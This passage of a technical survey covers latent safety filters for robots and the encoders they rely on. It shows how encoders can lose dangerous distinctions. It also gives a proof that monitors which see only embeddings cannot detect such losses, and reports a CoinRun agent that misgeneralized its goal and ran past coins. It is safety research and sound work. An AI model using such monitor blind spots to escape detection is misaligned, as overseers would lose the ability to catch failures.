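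People contribute their knowledge to the filter through labels before it runs. Unlike the ask-for-help agent, the filter has no stored cases to compare with and doesn't request help while running. But the networks that compute ℓ and V are continuous functions of the embedding, so they give almost the same output for embeddings that are close enough together. The filter therefore also depends on nearby embeddings representing similar levels of danger.

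### How well the filters work

In a simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle, the researchers could compare the filter with the exact answer. They trained one filter on images and another on the car's true position and heading. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.984 for the image filter and 0.987 for the other. Of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could keep the car safe, the image filter's safety policy succeeded from 240 and the other filter's policy from 246. In this simple task, working from an embedding reduced performance only slightly.

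The filter also helped in tasks where nobody could define the danger in coordinates. In 50 runs of the block task, a red block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and the rate at which the robot safely lifted the green block rose from 64% to 80%. For the Skittles test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations of a person lifting a sealed bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this controller spilled candy in 73.4% of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills involved a single candy.

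The researchers trained the filter only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It also prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder gave similar-looking bags similar embeddings, while the network that predicts movement had been trained only on soft bags. If so, the same property that let the filter handle new colors, which don't affect spilling, made it fail with a stiffer material, which does.

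Even a perfect solution for V would protect the robot only from what the researchers call failures "in its representation of the world". Mootz and colleagues have since proved that such filters can fail without any sign of it in the embedding.

### When the world model's predictions are wrong

A filter trained inside a world model inherits that model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. In the training data, the car never enters one of them. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that learns from such predictions will treat driving into the region as safe.

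Their filter, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a danger in itself. They trained several networks to predict the next embedding, each starting from different random settings. These networks tend to agree where there is plenty of training data and to disagree where there is little. UNISafe adds the amount of disagreement, u, to the embedding as an extra coordinate and uses a new margin:

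min{ ℓ(z), κ(u* − u) }

Here u* is the largest disagreement the filter accepts, and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the networks disagree too much. The reachability analysis is unchanged, so the robot avoids moves that would lead to either kind of state.

Seo and colleagues chose u* using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds. They measured the disagreement in recordings kept out of training and set u* so that familiar situations would rarely exceed it. The resulting guarantee covers false alarms but not missed dangers, because they had no sample of the unknown dangers to test on.

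In one simulation, the car's training data contained only safe runs, so the whole danger zone was new. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the researchers replaced the disagreement with an estimate of how rare the predicted embedding was, the system recognized only 56% of unsafe states, or 87% if the estimate also took the action into account. They explain that the world model tends to predict familiar-looking embeddings even for unfamiliar situations, a form of feature collapse.

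An agent that measured the distance from such a prediction to the nearest stored case would probably miss the same dangers. The ask-for-help agent is slightly better placed because it encodes what the camera shows rather than a prediction, but whether that helps depends on whether the encoder keeps the difference.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

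| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it overrode the robot about five times as often as the original filter did and left more tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings of moves that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

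### Measuring danger by similarity to a picture

AnySafe, a filter by Agrawal and colleagues, comes closest to using embedding distance itself as the measure of danger, since it compares the current state with a user's picture of something to avoid. In the simulated car, the filter with raw embeddings classified 99.1% of safe states correctly but labeled 48% of unsafe states as safe. Adding their projector improved accuracy only on unsafe states, reducing the share labeled as safe to 8.2%. A filter trained to avoid one fixed region reduced it to 4.1%, so letting users choose the danger after training caused fairly few additional errors.

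AnySafe uses distance in the opposite way from the ask-for-help algorithm. Its stored picture shows a danger, so being near it is bad. A learned distance that is too large can therefore make a dangerous state look safe, whereas for the ask-for-help agent the harmful error is a distance that is too small. Adjusting an encoder's distances to be more cautious for one use would make them less safe for the other.

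Agrawal and colleagues also had to choose the similarity score at which two images count as too similar. They took pairs of images in which the car's positions were less than 0.5 meters apart and set a threshold that should catch at least 99.5% of such pairs. This method, again conformal prediction, limits how many dangers the similarity score misses, provided that new pairs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. However, the filter applies the threshold to the learned safety value, which has errors of its own. In practice, the researchers could change the radius without retraining the filter. When they set it to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 meters, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 meters, slightly more than the radius each time.

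They then tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. Similarity between raw embeddings was again useless as a measure of danger, even though they came from DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder. With a projector, the filter could avoid a region halfway between two others, which none of three single-region filters flagged as dangerous. But the projector needed 300 recordings labeled with the chocolates' positions, so the researchers had to know in advance that position mattered. The second coordinate in the X-ray example required similar advance knowledge.

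### Why a classifier gives a poor measure of danger

Most latent safety filters learn their margin function from yes-or-no labels, which indicate which side of the failure boundary a state is on but not how far it is from the boundary. Training penalizes a safe state only if its margin is below some fixed positive number, and a failed state only if its margin is above the corresponding negative number. A function that is flat on both sides and drops sharply at the boundary avoids every penalty, and trained classifiers come close to this shape.

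Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show how this limits a safety filter. When the safety value is flat, almost all actions look equally safe until the robot is right at the edge. The filter then has to take over completely, which often stops the robot from doing its job. They wanted a filter that would make small corrections earlier, by choosing the action closest to the one the robot intended, subject to

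V(next state) ≥ α V(current state)

for some α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and the value is now 0.5, for example, the next state must have a value of at least 0.45. A function that satisfies this kind of condition is called a control barrier function. The rule lets the robot approach danger only gradually, but it needs a value that falls gradually too.

The researchers prove a limit on how steep the value can be:

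L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }, provided that γL_f < 1

L_V, L_ℓ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the safety value, the margin function and the dynamics. If the robot takes the same action in two states, the next states are at most L_f times as far apart as the original two.

The proof compares the values of two states a distance d apart, using the discounted equation. If the present margin determines the value, the two values differ by at most L_ℓ · d. If the future determines it, the present margin contributes at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ · d to the difference. One step later the states are at most L_f · d apart, so the future contributes at most γL_V L_f · d. This gives L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Solving for L_V gives the second term in the theorem and requires dividing by 1 − γL_f, which must therefore be positive.

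If the dynamics never push states apart, so that L_f is at most 1, the value is no steeper than the margin. Otherwise the condition is very restrictive, because the researchers trained their filter with γ = 0.995, which requires L_f to be below about 1.005. The value could be up to 4.9 times as steep as the margin at L_f = 1.004, and up to 200 times at 1.005.

The simulated car that Nakamura and colleagues use appears to break the condition, because two cars in the same place with different headings move apart. With a time step of 0.1 and the researchers' units for position and heading, the car's equations give an L_f of about 1.05, so the theorem would apply only with a γ below about 0.95. Contact with objects makes the problem worse, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a robot hits something. They acknowledge that contacts can make the bound weak, and that the theorem's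 assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in a world model's embedding space.

The theorem shows that a smooth margin makes the value smooth under the stated condition, but it doesn't show that a steep margin must make the value steep. For example, if every state led to the same failure whatever the robot did, the undiscounted value would be the same everywhere, however sharply the margin jumped. The evidence for smoothing the margin therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

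### Smoothing the margin

To get a smooth margin without asking people for more detailed labels, Nakamura and colleagues borrowed a technique from the training of image generators. They picked one safe embedding and one failed embedding at random and then picked a random point on the straight line between them. At that point they measured the gradient of the margin function, which gives its steepness, and added a penalty to the training objective:

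(‖∇ℓ‖ − β)²

The penalty is zero when the steepness equals a chosen target β, which was 0.1 for the simulated car and 0.02 for the robot arm. It discourages steepness only at the sampled points, so it does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole function. Another part of the objective pushes safe states toward high margins and failed states toward low ones, and a third keeps the sign correct, so that negative margins still mean failure. Together, the three parts make the margin change gradually instead of abruptly.

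In the car simulation, the largest change in the margin during a single time step fell by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classification of safe and failed states stayed about as accurate. The researchers then compared their gradual filter with one that switches fully to the safety policy. The gradual filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the penalty and 13% smaller without it. This somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because the switching filter made larger corrections when trained with the penalty. The gradual filter's average correction was 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without it. The car avoided collisions in all 100 runs with the penalty, in 97% of runs without it and in 41% with no filter.

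The full system, LatentCBF, also changes the training data. Earlier filters learned their safety values mainly from the safety policy's cautious actions, so their estimates were poor for the actions a robot takes when trying to finish a task. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs on an equal mix of both kinds of action. In a test on the robot arm, a version without this mix moved erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials.

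They then had the arm pick up the bag of Skittles using a controller that had learned both safe and unsafe ways of grasping it. Each filter had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual filter without the penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

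With LatentCBF, safe task success rose from 38% to 80%, but all three filters prevented every spill, so the gain was in usefulness, not safety. The other two filters prevented spills by leaving the bag on the table. The improvement varied widely by starting position. Where the unfiltered controller always spilled, LatentCBF lifted the bag safely every time. Where the controller switched between safe and unsafe grasps, LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials and stalled in the rest, partly because its corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions the controller had not learned to handle.

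### A smooth estimate does not make the risk smooth

The ask-for-help guarantee requires local generalization, which is a condition on the actual chance of catastrophe. The gradient penalty smooths only an estimate of danger, so a smooth margin function doesn't ensure that this condition holds.

In the X-ray example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops by 0.3 between ignored spots of 2.99 mm and 3.01 mm. If a smooth function of spot size is fitted to this chance with its slope limited to 1 per millimeter, its values for the two spots can differ by at most 0.02, so it must be wrong by at least 0.14 for one of the two patients. Making the function smoother increases this minimum error. If an encoder gave both spots the same embedding, any function of that embedding would be wrong by at least 0.15 for one of them.

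A safety filter can tolerate this better than the guarantee can, because the filter mainly needs the margin to have the right sign. A function that gives 0.01 for the smaller spot and −0.01 for the larger one is very smooth and classifies both correctly. Dividing any margin function by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times smaller and changes none of its signs, so we can't infer how quickly the real danger changes from a small Lipschitz constant for the margin. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues uses L to bound the actual harm from borrowed advice, so the size of the jump matters there.

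The gradient penalty cannot reduce that L, because it does not change the distances between situations. In the simulation, Nakamura and colleagues did not let the margin function's training change the embeddings, and on the robot arm they used a pretrained image encoder without training it further. AnySafe's projector does change distances, but only to match the labels its designers chose, and a danger that those labels leave out can still lie right next to a safe situation.

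## How does an encoder come to lose a dangerous difference?

Engineers train an encoder by choosing a task and letting an algorithm gradually adjust the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does the task. If telling two situations apart lowers the loss, the encoder will probably learn to do it. Otherwise, training may remove the difference or preserve it by chance, even if the difference is dangerous, because danger affects what the encoder learns only if it affects the loss.

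The term "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues. Which inputs collapse depends on the training task.

### Classification

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a small example. Each input has two numbers, both drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a little noise, the correct label depends only on whether the first number is positive, so the best possible classifier uses only the first number. If the second number is a medical measurement, an input of (1, 1000) means the patient needs attention at once, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the same input is no cause for concern. The training data look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the second number matters. An encoder that drops the second number puts this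 patient at distance zero from an ordinary patient whose first number is also 1.

Training a classifier can also push the embeddings of different inputs together. In networks trained for a long time, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink toward a single point, an effect called neural collapse. A pedestrian waiting on the curb and one stepping into the road have the same label, so classification doesn't require keeping their embeddings apart, even though a driver should respond to them differently.

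Neural collapse can also help a network detect unfamiliar kinds of object. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of an image classifier trained on 100 kinds of object. Layers with stronger collapse were better at flagging new kinds of object (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning to classify them (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space where something new can stand out. An ask-for-help agent using such a layer might therefore notice an unfamiliar kind of object and still miss a dangerous difference between two pedestrians.

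An encoder might also miss an unfamiliar object. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues trained a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

They then tested two methods that estimate uncertainty from positions in embedding space. Both had learned to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, and had to recognize photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The score was the chance that a method would assign higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even though both methods classified about 94% of familiar images correctly, one scored 0.498, no better than guessing, and the other scored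 0.876. With a different network, trained under limits on how far it could shrink or stretch distances, both methods scored about 0.96.

In these two methods, the loss itself encourages collapse. It contains the term

log det(K + σ²I)

where K is a table of similarities between the embeddings of the training inputs and σ² is the amount of noise. For two inputs with similarity k and almost no noise, this is log(1 − k²), which is −0.29 when k is 0.5 and −3.9 when k is 0.99. Once the predictions fit the data as well as they can, training can still lower the loss by moving embeddings closer together.

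Two classifiers can make identical predictions and still differ in which situations their encoders place near each other. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added a summary of each image's colors to its embedding. The classifier's last layer gave the new coordinates no weight, so every prediction stayed the same. But on one set of photographs, a measure of how far a change of color moves the embedding rose by 0.154.

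### Reconstruction

An encoder trained to keep enough information to rebuild the whole image can still miss small objects. In this kind of training, a second network, the decoder, tries to reproduce the image from the embedding, and the loss is the total error over all pixels. Small objects contribute very little to that total.

Okada and Taniguchi (2020) call the result "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. They studied Dreamer, a system that learns to control simulated robots from 64-by-64-pixel images. In five difficult tasks, it often failed to reproduce small or thin objects that the robot needed to find. If such an object covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels, omitting it adds no more to the loss than an extra error 1/255 as large on each of the other pixels. When the embedding has limited room, encoding the floor slightly more accurately can therefore lower the loss more than encoding the object.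 The embedding could omit a cable stretched across a corridor for the same reason.

One remedy is to give important pixels more weight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights each pixel by how the controller responds when that part of the image is covered. This protects whatever the controller already reacts to. But a controller that has never encountered a cable may steer the same way whether or not the cable is visible, in which case the cable gets a low weight.

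Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder, so the encoder no longer has to describe the floor. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that encoders without a decoder can also discard details that are visually small but critical to a decision, such as thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object.

### Invariance to image changes

Many image encoders learn without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it and shifting its colors, and the loss falls when the copies get similar embeddings. In contrastive learning, a common version of this method, the loss also falls when different photographs get dissimilar embeddings. The people who choose the alterations are therefore choosing which differences the encoder is trained to ignore.

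In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of one such choice, rotating the training photographs. They trained one encoder without rotation and another with random quarter turns, then froze both and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings to predict which of four orientations an image was in. Accuracy was 61.1% with the first encoder and 43.3% with the second, compared with 25% for guessing. Object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. Losing information about orientation is harmless for a flower photographed from above, but a rescue robot should not treat a car on its roof like an upright one.

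*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof that the training loss of DINO, a widely used encoder of this general type, favors ignoring appearance. DINO compares its outputs for two altered copies of an image, and for any given output on one copy, the loss is lowest when the output on the other is identical. At a perfect minimum, changes in color, contrast and style would therefore not affect the output. Actual training stops short of that minimum, so some of this information usually survives.

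Encoders can also lose whatever the two copies do not share. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) reports an experiment with images that combined a digit, its position and a background. When the paired images had only the background in common, the encoder learned almost nothing about the digit or its position.

In driving, the appearance of a scene can signal danger. Reflections show that a road is wet, and a pale veil over the scene may be fog. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, point out that training for invariance treats such signs as noise. They built an encoder with a separate part for appearance and, after some further training with labels, tested it against two standard encoders on recognizing weather conditions. Theirs had an F1 score of 97%, compared with 91% for MoCo-v3, which learns invariance, and 87% for I-JEPA, which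 predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image.

Scores of 91% and 87% suggest that most of the information about the weather was still there, but a classifier can use a difference that is far too small to matter to a distance. Suppose wet and dry roads differ by 0.01 in one coordinate, while two ordinary street scenes are about 1 apart. A classifier can multiply that coordinate by 100, but Euclidean distance doesn't rescale it, so including the coordinate changes a distance of 1 to only 1.00005. An ask-for-help agent with a familiarity threshold of 0.1 would then treat a wet road as familiar and rely on advice about a dry one.

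### Predicting the next embedding

I-JEPA and the encoder in Zhao's experiments both learn by predicting embeddings instead of pixels. For robots, the prediction usually runs forward in time. A network P predicts the next embedding from the present one, zₜ, and the robot's action aₜ, and the loss is the average of

‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every observation the same embedding. Designers therefore add a term that keeps the embeddings spread out. One such term, SIGReg, pushes them toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

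In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that an encoder can satisfy both terms perfectly and still discard everything needed to keep a robot stable. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small disturbance grows unless something corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on end.

Their construction is easy to follow with two numbers. Let u be unstable and s stable, and let an action a change them at each step as follows:

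u′ = 1.2u + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

Suppose the encoder keeps s, suitably rescaled, and drops u. The next value of s depends only on s and a, so the prediction is perfect. If s follows a bell curve in the training data, its rescaled values also satisfy SIGReg, and the loss is as low as it can be. But two systems with the same s then have the same embedding, even if one starts with u = 0 and the other with u = 0.01. If nobody acts, u stays at 0 in the first system and reaches about 91 after 50 steps in the second.

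For linear systems like this one, Toso and colleagues also prove that a controller working only from embeddings can stabilize the system if and only if the encoder preserves every mode in which disturbances do not die out on their own. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) also concludes that predicting forward is not enough to preserve unstable modes. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives a more general result, separating what an embedding must contain for prediction from what it must contain for control, so an embedding can be sufficient for prediction but not for control.

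The proof shows only that training can end this way, so Toso and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a cart had to keep a pole upright for 300 steps. A simple linear controller, designed from the learned embeddings and predictions, failed in all ten trials when training had used prediction and SIGReg. It succeeded in all ten when they replaced SIGReg with inverse dynamics, a task in which a network infers the robot's actions from the first and last embeddings of a short sequence. In another experiment, planning in the SIGReg models moved a simulated two-legged walker forward less than a meter on average. The walker covered 9.15 meters with inverse dynamics and 14.43 meters when planning used the true simulator.

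The SIGReg models' embeddings evidently still contained enough information about the pole's tilt for two other planners to balance it in at least nine trials out of ten. These planners search through many possible sequences of actions and keep revising their plans. The information was evidently too distorted for the linear controller, and for an agent that relies on distances, such distortion can be as bad as losing the information.

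Training an encoder to predict what happens next tends to preserve differences that affect what happens next, which is probably why Zhao's encoder separated robots with normal and heavy torsos. Also training it to infer the robot's actions, known as inverse dynamics, helps preserve whatever those actions can change. Toso and colleagues prove that, in a linear system with varied enough training actions, an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction of the actions keeps every direction in the state space that the robot can influence within the length of the sequence.

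That works for a tilting pole, but not for every danger. In the earlier example of two corridors with a hole on different sides, the robot cannot move the hole. Until the robot falls in, a step to the left looks the same in both corridors, so the encoder can identify the actions without recording where the hole is. If the training data contain no falls, predicting the next embedding does not require recording the hole's position either.

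### Behavioral metrics

A more direct approach is to decide what the distances should mean and train the encoder to match them. Bisimulation metrics do this with rewards. Two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to similar states afterwards. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, study a version that assumes the agent follows a fixed policy. When each state has only one possible successor, it is

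d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ d(x′, y′)

Here r is the reward under the policy, x′ and y′ are the next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1. When the next states are random, the last term compares their probability distributions. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between any two embeddings approximates d.

With such a metric, the values of two states (the total discounted reward the policy can expect from each) never differ by more than the distance d between them. The ask-for-help guarantee could use this bound. Suppose the reward is −1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, and that a catastrophe ends the run. A state's value is then minus the discounted probability of catastrophe, so the discounted risk under that policy is Lipschitz in d with constant 1. None of the other objectives described here gives a comparable bound.

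Unfortunately, the metric has nothing to work with if no catastrophe ever occurs. Let Δ be the largest difference in reward between any two states, and D the largest distance. The formula gives D ≤ Δ + γD, and therefore

D ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

If all rewards are equal, Δ is zero and so is every distance. An encoder that matches the metric perfectly then gives every state the same embedding. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves the same kind of collapse for a related metric based on the angle between embeddings, and describes it as inevitable when the reward is always zero.

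Suppose a careful driver on a mountain road gets a reward of −1 for going over the edge and 0 for everything else. The driver never goes over, so the reward stays at zero whether the car is in the middle of the lane or half a meter from the drop, and the distance between those two positions is zero. More data from the same driver wouldn't change this, because the two positions really do have the same future rewards under that driver's policy.

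The original bisimulation metric compares the two states under every possible action and uses the largest difference. Steering toward the drop sends one car over and not the other, so this version keeps the two states apart. But computing it requires knowing what steering toward the drop would do, either from recorded accidents or from a model that already predicts them. The maximum over all actions is also hard to compute when actions are continuous, which is one reason researchers turned to the policy-based version.

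Adding ordinary rewards, such as a reward for progress along the road, prevents total collapse, but the distances then reflect progress. The embedding distance between two cars that advance at the same speed is still zero, no matter how close one of them is to the edge.

The proposed remedies were meant to help agents learn tasks with rare rewards, and they are poorly suited to catastrophe risk. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the agent an extra reward for reaching states it cannot yet predict. This helped in their simulations, but near a cliff it would encourage dangerous exploration. They also add inverse dynamics, which has the limits already described. They warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations.

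*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the actual rewards with noisy predictions of them and proves that the largest distance in a region without rewards then stays above zero on average. But the separation comes from the noise. If the noise has variance Σ, two independent predictions with the same mean differ by 2√(Σ/π) on average, whether they belong to a safe state and a dangerous one or to two safe ones. This stops the embeddings from collapsing to a point, but the proof does not show that the car near the edge is embedded farther from the car in the middle of the lane than any other car is.

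### The coin on the right

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest test of what such a loss does to an ask-for-help agent. The test uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Benjamin Plaut, a co-author of the paper, is also an author of the ask-for-help guarantee.

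The researchers trained an agent with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, served as a mentor that the first agent could ask for an action at each step. The researchers ran every method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin under different methods when it asked for help equally often.

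With their first five methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure of its next action. All five worked about equally well, and better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, which was the actual novelty.

Next they tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to place familiar inputs inside the smallest possible sphere in an embedding space and scores a new input by its distance from the center. They gave one detector the raw image of the game and another the agent's latent, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The detector on latents did clearly better than the one on raw images, which did only slightly better than the first five methods. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels of the raw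 image to stand out, as happens with small objects in reconstruction.

The researchers then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. The random agent did much better than the first five methods and about as well as the detector on latents. It asked throughout the level, so the mentor could help before the agent had run past the coin. The detector on latents also asked throughout the level, and the researchers found no connection between its questions and the appearance of the coin.

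To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two helper policies directly on the test levels. Each one only decided whether to use the agent's action or the mentor's. One saw the image and the other saw the agent's latent. Both reached the coin far more often than any earlier method, but they asked at different times:

| What the helper policy saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
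|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the image asked for help only when the coin was present. The helper with the latent asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was present, mostly near ledges. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so asking for help with the jump was a good strategy even for a policy that could not detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's latent does not represent the coin at all. This fits the training task, where the coin's position never varied, so detecting it could not have increased the agent's reward.

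The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The detector on latents did poorly, but this is weak evidence because the detector on raw images also did poorly, and those images certainly contained the coin. The helper policies are better evidence, though the latent might still contain a weak trace of the coin that was harder to use than the information about the ledges. Training a classifier to find the coin's position from the latent would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such test. The study also covered only one game and one training algorithm, and the failure it examined, missing a coin, was not catastrophic.

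A weak trace would hardly help a distance-based agent, because a level with the coin in the middle would still have an embedding close to those of familiar levels without a coin there.

### Large pretrained encoders

The CoinRun agent learned from a single game with one kind of reward. Encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images learn from far more varied data, but their training loss still doesn't penalize them for discarding some differences.

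CLIP, published by OpenAI in 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions. A caption such as "a dog in a park" fits the photograph whichever way the dog is facing, so matching the two doesn't require CLIP to encode the direction. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched large collections for pairs of images whose embeddings were nearly identical in CLIP (similarity above 0.95) but quite different in DINOv2, which learned from images alone (similarity below 0.6). They found many pairs that a person could tell apart at a glance, and sorted the differences into nine kinds, including direction, number and viewpoint. Larger versions of CLIP did better on only two of the nine.

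Negation causes similar trouble in text. Most captions describe what a picture shows, so a model that matches captions to pictures can do well even if the word "no" has little effect on its output. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud and colleagues tested such models on about 79,000 examples with negated descriptions, and the models often did no better than chance. Further training on millions of artificial captions with negations improved the results considerably, so the weakness came at least partly from the training data. If an encoder places "there is a person behind the truck" close to "there is no person behind the truck", an agent may reverse with someone behind the truck because it reused advice given when no one was there.

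Whether a dangerous difference is lost also depends on how the rest of the system uses the encoder. DINOv2 could distinguish the pairs that CLIP confused, yet its raw similarities were useless as a measure of danger in the AnySafe experiment with chocolates. In 2026, Toso and colleagues tested DINOv2 on steering a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. They froze the pretrained encoder and trained a small network on top of it to predict the next embedding. A planner reached the goal in five of ten trials, compared with nine or ten for encoders trained from scratch on the maze with inverse dynamics. With iBOT, another pretrained encoder, it succeeded every time. DINO-WM, an earlier world model also built on DINOv2, succeeded in eight of ten trials, so the small network on top probably lost information that DINOv2 had kept.

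## Can a monitor that sees only the embedding notice what was lost?

Mootz and colleagues prove that for some systems, no monitor that sees only the embedding can detect that the encoder has dropped a dangerous difference, however sophisticated the monitor is. This includes monitors that run while the robot operates and compare the world model's predictions with what happens next, or look for unusual patterns in the embeddings. Mootz and colleagues also work out when the lost information does only limited harm.

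### Certificates and the fiber defect

Let x be the physical state and z = E(x) its embedding. A function h(x) measures true safety, and the state is safe if h(x) is zero or more. A monitor that receives only z cannot compute h, so it has to rely on some function φ(z) instead. Mootz and colleagues call φ a certificate if

φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach.

A certificate φ never overstates safety, so a state is safe whenever φ(z) is zero or more. But φ gives every state in a fiber the same value, which can't be higher than the safety of the worst reachable state in that fiber. If two reachable states with safety 0.9 and −0.2 have the same embedding, φ can be at most −0.2 for both, and the monitor has to treat the safe state as unsafe too.

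The fiber defect measures this gap. For each embedding z, one picks a reference state x_z in the fiber and computes

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)]

over all reachable states x in that fiber. If the state with safety 0.9 is the reference, the defect is 1.1. States safer than the reference don't add to it. An encoder can discard a great deal of information and still have a defect of zero, provided that safety is constant within each fiber.

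### A failure that leaves no trace

The impossibility proof uses a system with two coordinates and a control input u:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The encoder keeps the visible coordinate x₁ and drops the hidden coordinate x₂. The number c sets how strongly x₂ affects x₁. By itself, x₂ dies out if a is positive and grows if a is negative. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂ for some positive ℓ, so a large x₂ is dangerous.

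Now let c be 0 and a be negative, and let the controller do nothing. Take a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5 as an illustration, and compare two runs that both start with x₁ = 0:

- In the safe run, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so h is always 1.
- In the unsafe run, x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01·eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.005·eᵗ. Safety falls below zero after about 5.3 seconds and reaches about −109 after 10 seconds.

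The embedding z is 0 at every moment in both runs. With c = 0, the embedding changes at exactly the rate u, so a world model that predicts this rate makes no errors. The function 1 − z also satisfies the usual condition for a control barrier function, but its value stays at 1 while true safety falls without limit.

No monitor can do better, because its output depends only on the embeddings and actions so far, which are identical in the two runs. It must therefore raise the alarm in both runs or in neither. This holds for monitors with a perfect memory, neural networks of any size, and groups of networks that signal danger by disagreeing about the next embedding, as in UNISafe. A monitor that uses random numbers would raise the alarm with the same probability in both runs.

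### When does a certificate exist?

A certificate is impossible because the dropped coordinate never affects the embedding, grows without correction, and can reduce safety without limit as it grows. Changing any one of these properties changes the result.

If c is not zero, the hidden coordinate affects how the embedding moves, and a monitor can recover it as x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ also stays bounded, so it can lower safety only by a limited amount.

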